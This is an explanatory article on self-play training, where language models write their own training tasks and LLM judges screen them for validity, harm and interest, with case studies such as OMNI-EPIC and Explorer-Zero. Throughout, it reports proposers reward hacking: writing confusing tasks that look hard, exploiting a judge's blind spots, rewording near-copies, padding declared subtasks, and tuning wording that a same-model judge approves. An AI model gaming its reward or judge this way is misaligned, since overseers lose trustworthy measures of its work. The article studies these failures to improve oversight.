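# Language-model judges that screen self-generated training tasks for harm and validity

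## How models write their own training tasks, and what a judge checks

Some AI systems write their own training tasks. Usually, a proposer writes the tasks, and a solver attempts them and learns from the results. The two may be separate language models or one model under two prompts. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, a conjecturer or a questioner. People rarely read the tasks before the solver trains on them, so many systems add a judge, a language model that accepts, rejects or scores each task. Depending on the system, the judge checks whether a task is interesting, whether it makes sense, or whether training on it could do harm.

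Both roles are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, each output gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many of these systems compare outputs within a group, so the solver learns nothing from a task on which every attempt earns the same reward.

A solver can learn little more from a fixed collection of tasks once it gets them all right, which explains much of the demand for self-written tasks. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, call the supply of valid, solvable tasks of the right difficulty the limiting resource in training agents. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, write that agents trained on human bug reports and tests mostly learn to replay human work. They had one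 model plant bugs in real code and then repair them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose by 10.4 points, and it stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on human-written issues in the same code environments.

### The loop on one arithmetic task

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, ran about the barest version of the loop. Their only input was a prompt asking for an arithmetic problem with numbers of up to three digits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, played both roles. At the start the proposer wrote sums like 563 + 247 − 189. Twenty training steps later it wrote this:

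384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111

At this point a system can check the task before a model attempts it. Chen and colleagues did not include this check, but *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a loop for long tasks with many subtasks, discards any task with malformed output or a completion condition that nothing can verify, and gives the proposer a reward of zero for it.

Next the solver makes several attempts, four in this experiment. There is no answer key, so the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. In the published sample, the solver divided 384 by 104, got about 3.69, kept only the 3 and arrived at 235. The right answer is about 235.69. Suppose two of the four attempts end in 235, one in 235.69 and one in 236. The two that end in 235 earn a reward of 1, and the other two, including the correct one, earn 0. The solve rate, the share of attempts that count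 as correct, is one half.

Training then updates both models. The solver becomes more likely to drop the fraction. The proposer receives a reward of 1 because some, but not all, of the attempts agreed, and it becomes more likely to write similar problems. Chen and colleagues updated the solver at every step and the proposer at every fifth step. The loop then repeats with a new task.

So this imagined round would teach the solver a mistake and reward the proposer for the task that led to it. Such rounds evidently did not dominate, since accuracy on 4,096 program-generated multiplication problems rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing inside the loop corrects a wrong answer that the solver keeps agreeing on.

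### Hard tasks and broken tasks

Systems reward different levels of task difficulty. *CasePlay* (2026), which builds medical questions from case reports, adds the term 1 − 2|s − 0.5| to the proposer's reward, where s is the solve rate. This term peaks when the solver is right half the time. Wei and colleagues favor harder tasks. Their proposer's reward is 1 − 1.8s when s lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it gets 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs one time in eight and only 0.1 for a bug that the solver repairs half the time. If the solver always or never repairs the bug, the reward is −0.8.

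In all these formulas, s depends only on the solver's behaviour, and a solver can fail either because the task is too hard for it or because the task has no right answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, count a question as invalid if, for example, its definitions are ambiguous, a condition is missing or its assumptions contradict each other. Even the strongest solver can do well on such a question only by luck.

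When a trustworthy answer key or test exists, invalid tasks get confused with hard ones mostly at the lowest solve rates. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) sort programming tasks by solve rate and label a task "impossible" if the solver fails it ten times out of ten. A solver with a 5% chance on each attempt would fail all ten about 60% of the time, so the label covers both contradictory tasks and very hard ones. This wastes computation, but a proposer that gets no reward for unsolved tasks isn't trained to write more of them.

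Pseudo-labels make the problem much worse. If a question leaves out a condition, the solver may fill the gap differently from one attempt to the next. The vote then splits, and the proposer's reward treats a split vote as ideal difficulty. The division problem above could cause such a split, since it does not state whether the answer should be a whole number. *RISE* (2026), a self-training method for models that handle images, adds a validity judgment to the proposer's reward because the proposer could otherwise score well "merely by confusing the solver".

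In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to predict what short Python programs print. In some runs, a gate executed each proposed program twice and admitted it only if it ran without error and printed the same thing both times. A solver rewarded only for agreement among its own answers rose from about 14% accuracy to 67% with the gate on, but ended below 1% with it off. Once the solver had settled into giving the same wrong answers, it earned more reward on ambiguous programs than on clean ones, because its answers agreed more easily on them.

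The ungated runs also collapsed when Pu and colleagues scored the solver against the program's real output, with accuracy falling below 1%. The proposer had filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on incidental details such as Python's randomised hashing or the display of decimals. Its reward was one minus the solve rate, so unpredictable programs earned close to the highest reward available. A penalty for tasks that the solver never solves, as in Wei and colleagues' reward, would presumably have softened the collapse. It would not have removed the cause, since a program that prints one of two things at random can have a solve rate of one half and so escape the penalty.

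This is reward hacking, in which the training score rises without the achievement it was supposed to measure. It can happen without intent because the proposer's updates follow the reward, and here the reward could not distinguish difficulty from noise.

### What a program can check and what needs a judge

Chen and colleagues note that their loop has no safeguard to ensure that questions are "reasonable, safe, relevant, or interesting", and suggest asking a language model to filter or score them. Their list combines three separate questions: whether a task is valid, whether it is harmless, and whether it is useful for training. "What is 2 + 2?" is valid and harmless but too easy to be useful. A problem that gives a train's speed and asks how long the journey takes, without giving the distance, is harmless but invalid. A request for a program that steals saved passwords is harmful, but it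 can be valid, since a test can confirm that the program works, and it can be hard enough to teach the solver something.

Ordinary software can also check whether a task is valid. Absolute Zero, in which one model proposes and solves coding tasks, uses a code executor, which runs a program to see what happens. Wei and colleagues do much of this checking with execution alone. Their checks confirm that tests which used to pass now fail because of the planted bug, and then restore the changed files one at a time to see whether each contributes to it. Their system never writes a description of the bug in English, because the quality of free text is difficult to evaluate automatically. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a pipeline that builds tasks with executable environments and then adds a quality-assurance agent to remove ambiguous tasks and tests that do not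 match their tasks.

Running a program on test cases can miss errors. Wilf and colleagues give the example of checking whether a number is prime. If the only test is that the program answers "true" for 3, then a program that checks whether the number equals 3 passes. Proof checkers close this gap. Given a formal specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs are allowed and what the output must satisfy, the checker accepts a program only with a proof that covers every allowed input. It may reject some correct programs but should not accept an incorrect one. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all of its programs instead of only the proved ones, its first-attempt success rate on their main benchmark dropped from 65.6% to 31.8%.

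However, the guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification requires only a sorted output, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass. A proof also doesn't show that a theorem was worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, worked in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every proof. Without a judge, their proposer still drifted into convoluted statements that did not help the solver. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat the same tendency towards artificially complex theorems as a known problem of the approach.

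*CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a solver's success rate is easy to measure but does not show how much training on a task would help. This makes it appealing to ask a model directly. OMNI-EPIC, which programs open-ended environments in code, asks a model whether a task is interesting.

An executor is even less able to test for harm, because a harmful program runs just as well as a harmless one. A harm screen rejects tasks, or the environments where an agent would carry them out, if training with them could cause or teach harm. The pipeline in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a model for scientific work, screens for harm alongside other problems. Before turning user-contributed workflows into training tasks, it removes candidates that are infeasible, unsafe, low in quality or redundant, including workflows with external transactions or toxic content.

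Judges are attractive because they can address all of these questions, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rewards from language-model judges as bounded by the judge's own competence. Often the judge is the same model as the solver, given a different prompt, as in *RISE* and *CasePlay*. A model that drops the fraction when it solves 384 ÷ 104 may well approve 235 when it judges. Wording can also sway a judge, though not an executor. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's score for a model's answers stayed near 0.9 over five rounds of self-play while accuracy on held-out questions barely moved.

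### Four senses of "borderline"

A common worry about these loops is that the proposer will drift towards borderline tasks. Whether that is bad depends on what makes the tasks borderline.

The loop is supposed to generate tasks at the edge of what the solver can do. Wolf and colleagues define a useful task as one that the solver gets right in one, two or three of eight attempts. Their method raised the share of such tasks from 10.1% to 20.0% for one small model on code puzzles, which they count as a success.

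Validity has a border too, between a question that is odd but answerable and one that is broken. Drifting towards that border is a failure, and the ungated runs of Pu and colleagues show where the drift can lead. For novelty, the border is between a new task and an old one in different words. Li and colleagues give an example in which an automatic repetition penalty counted two statements of the same sequence problem, with different wording and indexing, as unrelated. A proposer can keep rewording old tasks just enough to avoid such a penalty, indefinitely, and add nothing to the training data.

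A task is borderline if it falls just short of what the harm screen rejects. If the screen rejects tasks that involve payments, a task that fills a shopping basket and stops at the payment page is borderline. If the proposer drifted towards such tasks, that would mean it had learned what the screen rejects but not why.

One task can lie near several of these limits at once, as the division problem does for difficulty and validity. A reward for difficulty can directly push a proposer towards invalid tasks, because confusing tasks look difficult. No comparably simple mechanism links difficulty to harm, so evidence that tasks are becoming less valid is weak evidence that they are becoming more harmful.

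The judge's own scores cannot show whether the proposer has drifted, because a proposer that has learned to satisfy the judge and one that has learned to write good tasks will both score well. Detecting drift requires measuring the tasks with something that plays no part in the training reward. The multiplication test of Chen and colleagues was independent of the reward, but it measured the solver and reveals little about the tasks. A run in which the proposer never learned reached 93.4%, against 94.8% for the full loop, a gap within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues came closer when they took questions from R-Zero, an earlier loop for mathematics, and had a separate model assess whether each one was valid. Every system that puts a judge over its proposer needs a similar check on whether its tasks improved.

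## Why training a proposer on a judge's verdict differs from filtering its tasks

A system can use a judge's verdict as a filter or as a judge reward. A filter drops rejected tasks before the solver trains on them and keeps the verdict out of the proposer's training. A judge reward makes the judge's score part of what the proposer is trained to maximise. A judge with a low average error rate can work well as a filter and still ruin a proposer that trains on its scores.

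### What a filter does to the mix of tasks

Suppose that a share p of the proposed tasks is invalid, and that the judge passes valid tasks at rate a and invalid ones at rate b. Invalid tasks that pass then make up pb of all proposals, and valid tasks that pass make up (1 − p)a. The invalid share after filtering is

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

If 5% of tasks are invalid, and the judge passes a fraction a = 0.9 of valid tasks and b = 0.42 of invalid ones, filtering cuts the invalid share to 2.4%. Filtering multiplies the odds that a task is invalid by b/a, so it helps whenever the judge passes invalid tasks less often than valid ones.

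The rate b is an average over all invalid tasks. One judge might pass 42% of every kind of invalid task, while another rejects most kinds but fails to detect one. If their averages are equal, both judges pass the same number of invalid tasks.

### What a reward does to it

A reward changes what the proposer writes, so p is no longer fixed. How far p moves depends on what constrains the proposer. Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate.

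Sort the tasks into kinds. Let sᵢ be the starting share of kind i, qᵢ its share after training and rᵢ its average reward. With a penalty of strength k, training maximises

Σ qᵢrᵢ − k Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/sᵢ)

while the shares must add up to 1. At the best mix, moving a sliver of probability from one kind to another gains nothing. This means that rᵢ − k log(qᵢ/sᵢ) has the same value for every kind, and solving for qᵢ gives

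qᵢ = sᵢ exp(rᵢ/k) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. So the optimal proposer multiplies each kind's starting share by exp(reward/k) and renormalises. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula for single outputs, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it for whole strategies, which correspond to kinds of task here.

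Training the proposer on a reward multiplies the odds between task kinds i and j by exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/k), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their rewards, whereas filtering multiplies the odds by the ratio of their pass rates. Halving k squares the exponential factor.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Most of the proposer's tasks are valid but fairly easy, so they earn a difficulty reward of only 0.2. Invalid tasks confuse the solver, so they look hard and earn 0.5. The judge catches most ordinary invalid tasks but passes one rare family as often as it passes valid tasks. The proposer's reward is the pass rate times the difficulty reward. Bailey and colleagues also multiply their judge's score by a reward for difficulty.

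| Kind of task | Starting share | Pass rate | Difficulty reward | Product | Share after filtering | Share after training, k = 0.1 | Share after training, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 97.6% | 84.2% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary invalid | 4% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Invalid, missed by the judge | 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.0% | 13.2% | 69.5% |

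Filtering leaves the missed family at about 1% of tasks, while training raises it to about 13% with a penalty of k = 0.1 and about 70% with k = 0.05. This happens because the missed family receives a reward 0.27 higher than valid tasks do, which multiplies its odds relative to them by 15 at k = 0.1 and by 221 at k = 0.05. Using the same judge to filter the trained proposer's tasks would not help, since it still passes the missed family at 0.9.

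The judge gives the right verdict 88% of the time on the original mix, but only 34% of the time on the mix that the proposer writes after training at k = 0.05. The judge is the same in both cases, so its accuracy depends on the tasks as well as on the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a real case of a judge whose accuracy depended on where it was measured, though the cause was tuning the judge's prompt, not training a proposer. The prompt was adjusted until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but agreement was 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

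Suppose an engineer has time for one improvement to the invented judge. Cutting the pass rate of ordinary invalid tasks from 0.3 to 0.05 raises accuracy on the original mix by one percentage point, while cutting the pass rate of the missed family from 0.9 to 0.3 raises it by only 0.6 points. The first change is better for a filter, leaving 1.3% invalid tasks instead of 1.7%. For a proposer trained at k = 0.05, however, the first change leaves 70% of the tasks invalid, which is no improvement, while the second reduces that share to 2.8%. Average accuracy on the starting tasks shows how well the judge works as a filter but not how well it works for training, because training pushes the proposer toward whichever of the judge's errors earn the most reward.

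### Why the difficulty reward matters

If the proposer's reward were the judge's pass rate alone, broken tasks that the judge misses would not become more common relative to valid ones. Both would receive 0.9, so their odds would stay at 95 to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves more generally that when the reward is pass or fail, the optimal distribution approaches the filtered one as the penalty shrinks. The missed tasks gain on valid ones only if something else gives them a higher reward, as a reward for difficulty does when broken tasks look hard.

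The formula also applies to a harm screen, but the example's numbers do not. A family of harmful tasks that the screen misses would receive the same 0.18 as ordinary valid tasks if it were equally easy for the solver, so its share would barely change. Its share would grow only if the harmful tasks were harder, or if some other part of the reward were higher for them.

The difficulty reward also complicates filtering, because many systems train the proposer on difficulty whether or not the judge's verdict is part of the reward. The filter formula remains correct, but this training raises p before the judge filters any tasks. If the proposer in the example trains on difficulty alone at k = 0.1 and the judge filters its output, 33% of the admitted tasks are invalid. If the verdict is also part of the reward and the judge still filters, the figure is 14%. Adding the verdict to the reward can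 therefore help, because the proposer is no longer rewarded for errors that the judge catches.

Pu and colleagues' experiment with a leaky version of their gate for Python programs shows how badly a filter can perform inside such a loop. The gate admitted every program that ran reliably (a = 1) and a chosen fraction b of the rest. The solver's accuracy on the task it was training for was 65.1% with b at 0.2 and 0.4% with b at 0.4. If p had stayed fixed, doubling b could at most have doubled the invalid share of admitted tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute the early collapse to feedback, in which the bad tasks that get in change what the proposer writes next.

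### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes the best possible proposer under the penalty, which training may not reach. Under the formula, starting out rare does little to stop a missed family from taking over. In the example, the family takes 99% of the tasks once k falls to about 0.03, and if it had started out a thousand times rarer, the threshold would still be about 0.017. But training can only reinforce tasks that the proposer writes. Over 10,000 proposals, a family with a 1% share turns up about a hundred times, while one with a share of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of turning up at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour that a method could produce from the behaviour that an optimiser discovers.

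Training can also narrow a model's output too far. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three-symbol sequences whose first and last symbols match. Nine sequences qualify, and the formula would have given each of them some probability. The model could not represent that distribution, and with a penalty of 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on one sequence.

Two systems show proposers shifting towards the tasks that are rewarded, although neither reward came from a language-model judge. Wolf and colleagues rewarded their proposer using a small classifier that predicts, from a frozen model's internal activity, whether a task has a useful difficulty. Before training, the most common topic accounted for 32% of code puzzles. Afterwards, 74% were about sorting order. Weaker penalties raised both the share of tasks with a useful difficulty and the concentration on one topic, and on mathematics a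 run with a penalty coefficient of 0.02 collapsed completely. (These coefficients are not directly comparable with k in the example, because the training method rescales rewards within each group.) Fresh solver attempts confirmed that the useful share had doubled, so the outcome was not simply reward hacking.

In *CompassPlay*, the reward for theorem proving measured whether training on a new theorem would push the solver in the same direction as training on a theorem shown to the proposer. A renamed copy of the shown theorem scores very well on this measure, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Under a plain difficulty reward, the rate fell below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the original reward by a measure of novelty kept the rate below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

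The judge may also change. Wolf and colleagues collected tasks that their classifier had wrongly scored as useful, trained a second classifier to reject them, and rewarded the proposer with the lower of the two scores. The proposer no longer concentrated on one topic as it had on sorting, and the most common topic fell back to 32% of tasks. 15% of tasks were useful, compared with 10% before any training and 20% with the original classifier. These results come from a single run. When they used a similar second classifier alone, the proposer exploited a new weakness in the judge by writing very easy string puzzles, and only 1.8% of its tasks were useful.

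The difficulty rewards change as the solver changes. If the solver starts giving the same wrong answer to every task in the missed family, those attempts will match the pseudo-label and count as correct, so the family will stop looking difficult. If the solver never gives an answer that counts as correct, a reward like that of Wei and colleagues penalises the family. Either outcome could shrink the family, but the first would do so only after the solver had learned the mistake.

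The example is too optimistic because it treats each verdict as random, giving every ordinary invalid task a 30% chance of passing. A real judge may pass the same 30% of these tasks every time. If the proposer can learn which tasks those are, they form another missed family. If all the verdicts were fixed, invalid tasks would make up about 91% of the mix at k = 0.05, instead of 70%.

### Pressure without a weight update

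A judge can put pressure on a proposer even if the proposer's weights never change. Some systems return a rejected task with the judge's reasons for rejecting it and let the proposer revise it. If the revision fixes the task, the feedback has worked as intended. But suppose revisions fix nothing and each verdict is an independent draw. An ordinary invalid task from the example then has a 76% chance of passing at least once in four tries, and the invalid share of tasks that pass the filter rises from 2.4% to 4.1%, close to the proposer's original 5%.

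In practice, a proposer rewrites its tasks in response to the judge's objections, not at random, and can choose wording that the judge scores highly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as judge. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human raters using the same rubric marked the last round down. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

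A control in the same experiment suggests that the history shared by writer and judge caused the gap. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when writer and judge saw different amounts of the history. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The experiment used essays rather than training tasks, but a system that lets its proposer revise could easily copy the control by sending the final draft to a judge that has not seen the earlier ones.

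Another method is to show the proposer accepted tasks as examples for the next ones. The judge's errors can then accumulate, because an accepted bad task stays in the collection and the proposer may imitate it. If the proposer reproduced the mix of its examples exactly, each round would apply the filter's factor b/a again, and n rounds would multiply the odds by (b/a)ⁿ. Ordinary invalid tasks would soon vanish, and the missed family would stay near 1%. But a family that the judge passed slightly more often, every time instead of nine times in ten, would grow from 1% to about 67% in fifty rounds. Repeated imitation can thus produce the same exponential growth as training.

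In practice the pressure is usually weaker, because a proposer does not copy its examples so faithfully and the system can replace them. Wahi points out that people can read, compare and roll back a stored prompt, which they cannot easily do with weights. But they may still miss the prompt's effect. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

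### What a rising acceptance rate can mean

In *Explorer-Zero*, the proposer explores a simulated environment, carries out a task there and saves the resulting state as the target for the solver. A filter with fixed rules then determines whether the solver trains on the task. The proposer must have submitted a description, the list of subtasks must contain no repeats, and every app or object in the description must have come up during the exploration. On AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the filter accepted about 45% of proposals early in training and about 80% later.

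Rejected proposals earn the proposer no reward, so these rules act as both a filter and a reward. A proposer could pass more often by learning to write better tasks, or by learning only to submit a description and name only things it had touched. A higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of better tasks. In the invented example, training at k = 0.05 raises the acceptance rate from 88% to 90% while the valid share falls from 95% to 30%.

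The filter's rules missed two flawed subtasks in one published proposal from late in training. The task was to create a Spotify playlist and add four named songs. Each declared subtask earns extra reward, and the proposer declared "log in" as one, although its prompt asked it not to declare such setup steps. It also declared a subtask of creating the playlist and adding relevant songs before it had added any, so the saved target for that subtask was an empty playlist. *Explorer-Zero* acknowledges that the checks measure whether a task was completed, not whether it was safe or appropriate, so a harmful task could pass in the same way.

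There is evidence that the tasks improved in some respects. In an analysis of the executed code, the number of subtasks per proposal whose results fed into later steps rose from 0.57 to 1.13, while the number of declared subtasks rose only from 0.89 to 1.19. Padding the list of subtasks would not produce that pattern. With the larger of the two models, the trained solver completed 59.67% of tasks on AppWorld's own tests, up from 25.15% before training. This shows that the solver learned something from the tasks, but not that the later tasks were better than the earlier ones.

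A blind comparison of accepted tasks from early and late in training could distinguish between the two explanations. Reviewers would see only the starting state and the description, write down what the finished state should be, and then compare their answer with the saved target. More agreement on late tasks would mean the proposer had learned to write better tasks, while less agreement despite rising acceptance would mean it had learned to fit the filter. The reviewers would also need to sort the mismatches by type, because average agreement can stay fairly high even when one type grows from 1% to 13%.

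## OMNI-EPIC: a judge of whether tasks are interesting

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to invent tasks for a simulated robot and write each task as a program. Another model judged whether each task was interesting, and the solver, a neural network that learned to control the robot, trained only on tasks that passed. OMNI-EPIC used the judge only as a filter and did not train the model that invented the tasks. No proof checker or code executor can test whether a task is interesting, so it is hard to tell when such a judge is wrong.

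### Why a model judges interest

The idea comes from an earlier system, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to train solvers that keep learning new skills indefinitely. An existing method chose tasks by learning progress, the recent change in the solver's success rate on a task. This avoids tasks that are too easy or impossible, but it doesn't exclude trivial variations. For example, a household robot could keep making progress forever by rearranging silverware in slightly new ways.

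Researchers had written many formulas for novelty and curiosity to deal with this. Zhang and colleagues distrust these formulas because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a solver rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues turned to language models because they are trained on huge amounts of text in which people write about what interests and bores them.

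Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law also applies to a language model used as a judge. They expect that if someone fine-tuned a task generator to produce tasks the model classifies as interesting, the model might eventually stop being a good indicator of interest. They suggest updating the judge with human ratings.

The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They labelled 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 "boring" ones, such as collecting a material several times, and 1,023 that the solver could never complete. When GPT-3 classified a task as boring, the system cut that task's sampling weight by a factor of 1,000. Solvers trained this way learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when tasks were selected by learning progress alone and 3 when they were selected at random. This nearly matched an "oracle" version that used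 the researchers' own labels in place of GPT-3's.

The match with the oracle is weak evidence that GPT-3 shares people's sense of what is interesting. The researchers supplied the labels, and the prompt's worked examples illustrated the same rule. In one example, the solver can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 called these boring too, as a person might. But the solver knew no English and had to learn each phrase separately, so the oracle counted the synonyms as interesting. Over all tasks, the solver learned 307 with GPT-3 as judge, 302 with no judge and 389 with the oracle. When they explained in the prompt that the solver did not understand language, it learned 393 with GPT-3 as judge.

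### One pass through the system

OMNI could only choose tasks from a fixed list or a narrow family, whereas OMNI-EPIC lets the proposer write the whole environment. It starts with an archive of three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.

1. The system picks an archived task at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five that the solver has learned and five that it has failed.
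2. The proposer, Claude 3 Opus, reads them and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model turns the description into a Python program for a physics simulator, including the objects, the robot's reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program crashes, the model sees the error message and tries to repair it. After five failed attempts, the system drops the task.
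4. The judge, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the system discards it.
5. The solver trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the network that learned the most similar archived task.
6. A success detector determines whether the solver has completed the task. If it has not, the system can revise the environment, for instance by simplifying it, and let the solver try again.
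7. The task enters the archive as learned or failed.

The proposer is already instructed to suggest interesting tasks, but it is given only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task stored elsewhere in it. Faldor and colleagues compare the second check to the literature search a researcher does to see whether an idea they got from a few papers is new.

However, the judge's standard is much looser than novelty. Under its prompt, a task is interesting if it meets any one of five criteria: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful according to humans. A task that repeats an old one could pass because it is useful.

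Two consecutive tasks from a published run suggest that this may happen. In both, the robot must push a two-metre cube weighing 5 kg into a target zone with a three-metre radius, on a flat square 50 metres across. They differ mainly in where the robot starts and when an attempt ends. The judge accepted a near-copy, unless the later task was a revision written after the solver failed the earlier one.

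### How the archive can drift

The proposer's weights never change, so it cannot learn the judge's tendencies through training. It also never receives the judge's reasons or the rejected tasks. The judge can influence it only through the archive, where accepted tasks become examples for later ones, so the judge's errors can still accumulate there.

In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the solver learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected only 1 as uninteresting. Removing one task in 23 can hardly change the mix of tasks.

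The success detector seems to have had more influence. After the solver failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing objects. This is intended, since the proposer should avoid tasks beyond the solver's ability. But Faldor and colleagues note that the solver sometimes failed because the reward was unsuitable or the environment was built incorrectly. The system archives these tasks as failed too, so a bug in the code could lead the proposer to avoid a good idea.

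The archive doesn't record rejected tasks, so the proposer could also keep suggesting types of task that the judge rejects. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, partly because task generation is random. However, they ran the proposer at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output, so most of the variation after a rejection would have to come from the random choice of archived task.

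### What the runs show

The longest published run had 200 passes, but it trained no solver and treated every task as learnable. The proposer moved well beyond its three starting tasks, adding moving platforms, levers and a search-and-rescue mission. The run shows that the proposer can keep inventing varied tasks, but not that the tasks work.

In one task from this run, the robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris and put them in the right bins, although according to the proposer's prompt the robot cannot pick things up. The program counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece then touches its bin. The robot might therefore succeed by pushing each piece against its bin, which is not the task described.

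To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues placed each task on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid and counted the occupied cells. The full system filled significantly more cells than either a version without the archive or one without any notion of interest. They ran each version three times and report p-values below 0.05 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares rankings. But with so few runs, all three runs of one version would outscore all three of an equally good version by chance one time in twenty. An exact test that counts each run once therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, so the reported values presumably come from an approximation. In shorter runs with real training, the differences were not always significant.

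A larger problem for assessing the judge is that, for the version without interest, Faldor and colleagues both removed the request for interesting tasks from the proposer's prompt and switched off the judge. The request alone could account for the whole difference, and the single rejection in the detailed run makes this more plausible. They could have isolated the judge's effect by keeping the request and removing only the judge. Training the solver on rejected tasks as well would have shown whether the judge was right to reject them.

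Other variations show how much the proposer's prompt matters. The solver learned 16 tasks in the detailed run, but only 7 when the proposer saw no failed tasks, 5 when it saw random examples instead of similar ones, and none when the prompt did not ask for learnable tasks. Faldor and colleagues present one run of each variation, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact numbers.

Faldor and colleagues also measured progress over time by extending an existing measure, ANNECS, which counts new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard and that the system eventually solves. They added the condition that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with tasks already solved. Over five runs, the full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions.

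This measure is partly circular, because a model's judgment of what is interesting helps both to select the tasks and to grade them. The added condition made no difference to the full system's score, since the model rated every learned task as interesting. The full system also beat the reduced versions on the original ANNECS, so its lead does not depend on a model's judgment of what is interesting. But the original ANNECS does not measure whether the tasks were interesting.

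As the runs went on, the solver learned a smaller share of the tasks it attempted. Faldor and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks became harder, though more faulty tasks could have the same effect. A comparison with solvers that learned each task from scratch supports their explanation. Solvers that built on earlier skills learned a median of 63% of tasks overall, against 37% for those that started from scratch, and the gap widened during the runs. Both kinds of solver would tend to fail at faulty tasks, so more faulty tasks would probably not widen the gap.

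### The success detector and its user study

All the measures of progress rely on the success detector. Faldor and colleagues first tried a model that uses images of the robot, but found it too inaccurate, so they had the model that writes the environment also write a function to test for success. This function is separate from the reward, so training does not push the solver to exploit the function's mistakes.

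The function can still be wrong. In one published task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. But the code reports success whenever the robot touches the wall, so driving into its side would be enough. If a mistake like this put the task in the archive as learned, the proposer would treat climbing as a skill that the solver already has.

Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of the robot and say whether it had completed its task. Their answers matched the success detector's 72.7% of the time. The researchers did not ask them whether the tasks were interesting, so the study is not evidence about the judge.

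It is also weaker evidence for the success detector than it appears. In the detailed run, the detector reported success on 16 of the 22 tasks that the solver attempted. Someone who answered "yes" to every video from that run would have agreed with the detector 72.7% of the time. The study may have used a different mix of videos, but its figure means little unless we know how often the detector reported success on them.

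### Whether people and models find the same things interesting

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting 18 mathematics problems were, most of them taken or adapted from school competitions. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of average ratings that another set accounts for. Models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78 against people. Two halves of the human group scored 0.72 against each other, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

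Agreement was much weaker on model-written problems. The best model's correlation with people was 0.336 (R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. Models that agreed well with people on human-written problems were not reliably better on model-written ones. This matters for OMNI-EPIC because, apart from its starting tasks, it gives its judge only model-written tasks.

The result is uncertain, however. The reported significance level implies a sample of only about two dozen problems, so the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.65. Mishra and colleagues had also asked the models for interesting problems and removed the invalid ones. If the remaining problems were all fairly interesting, a judge would have less variation to detect.

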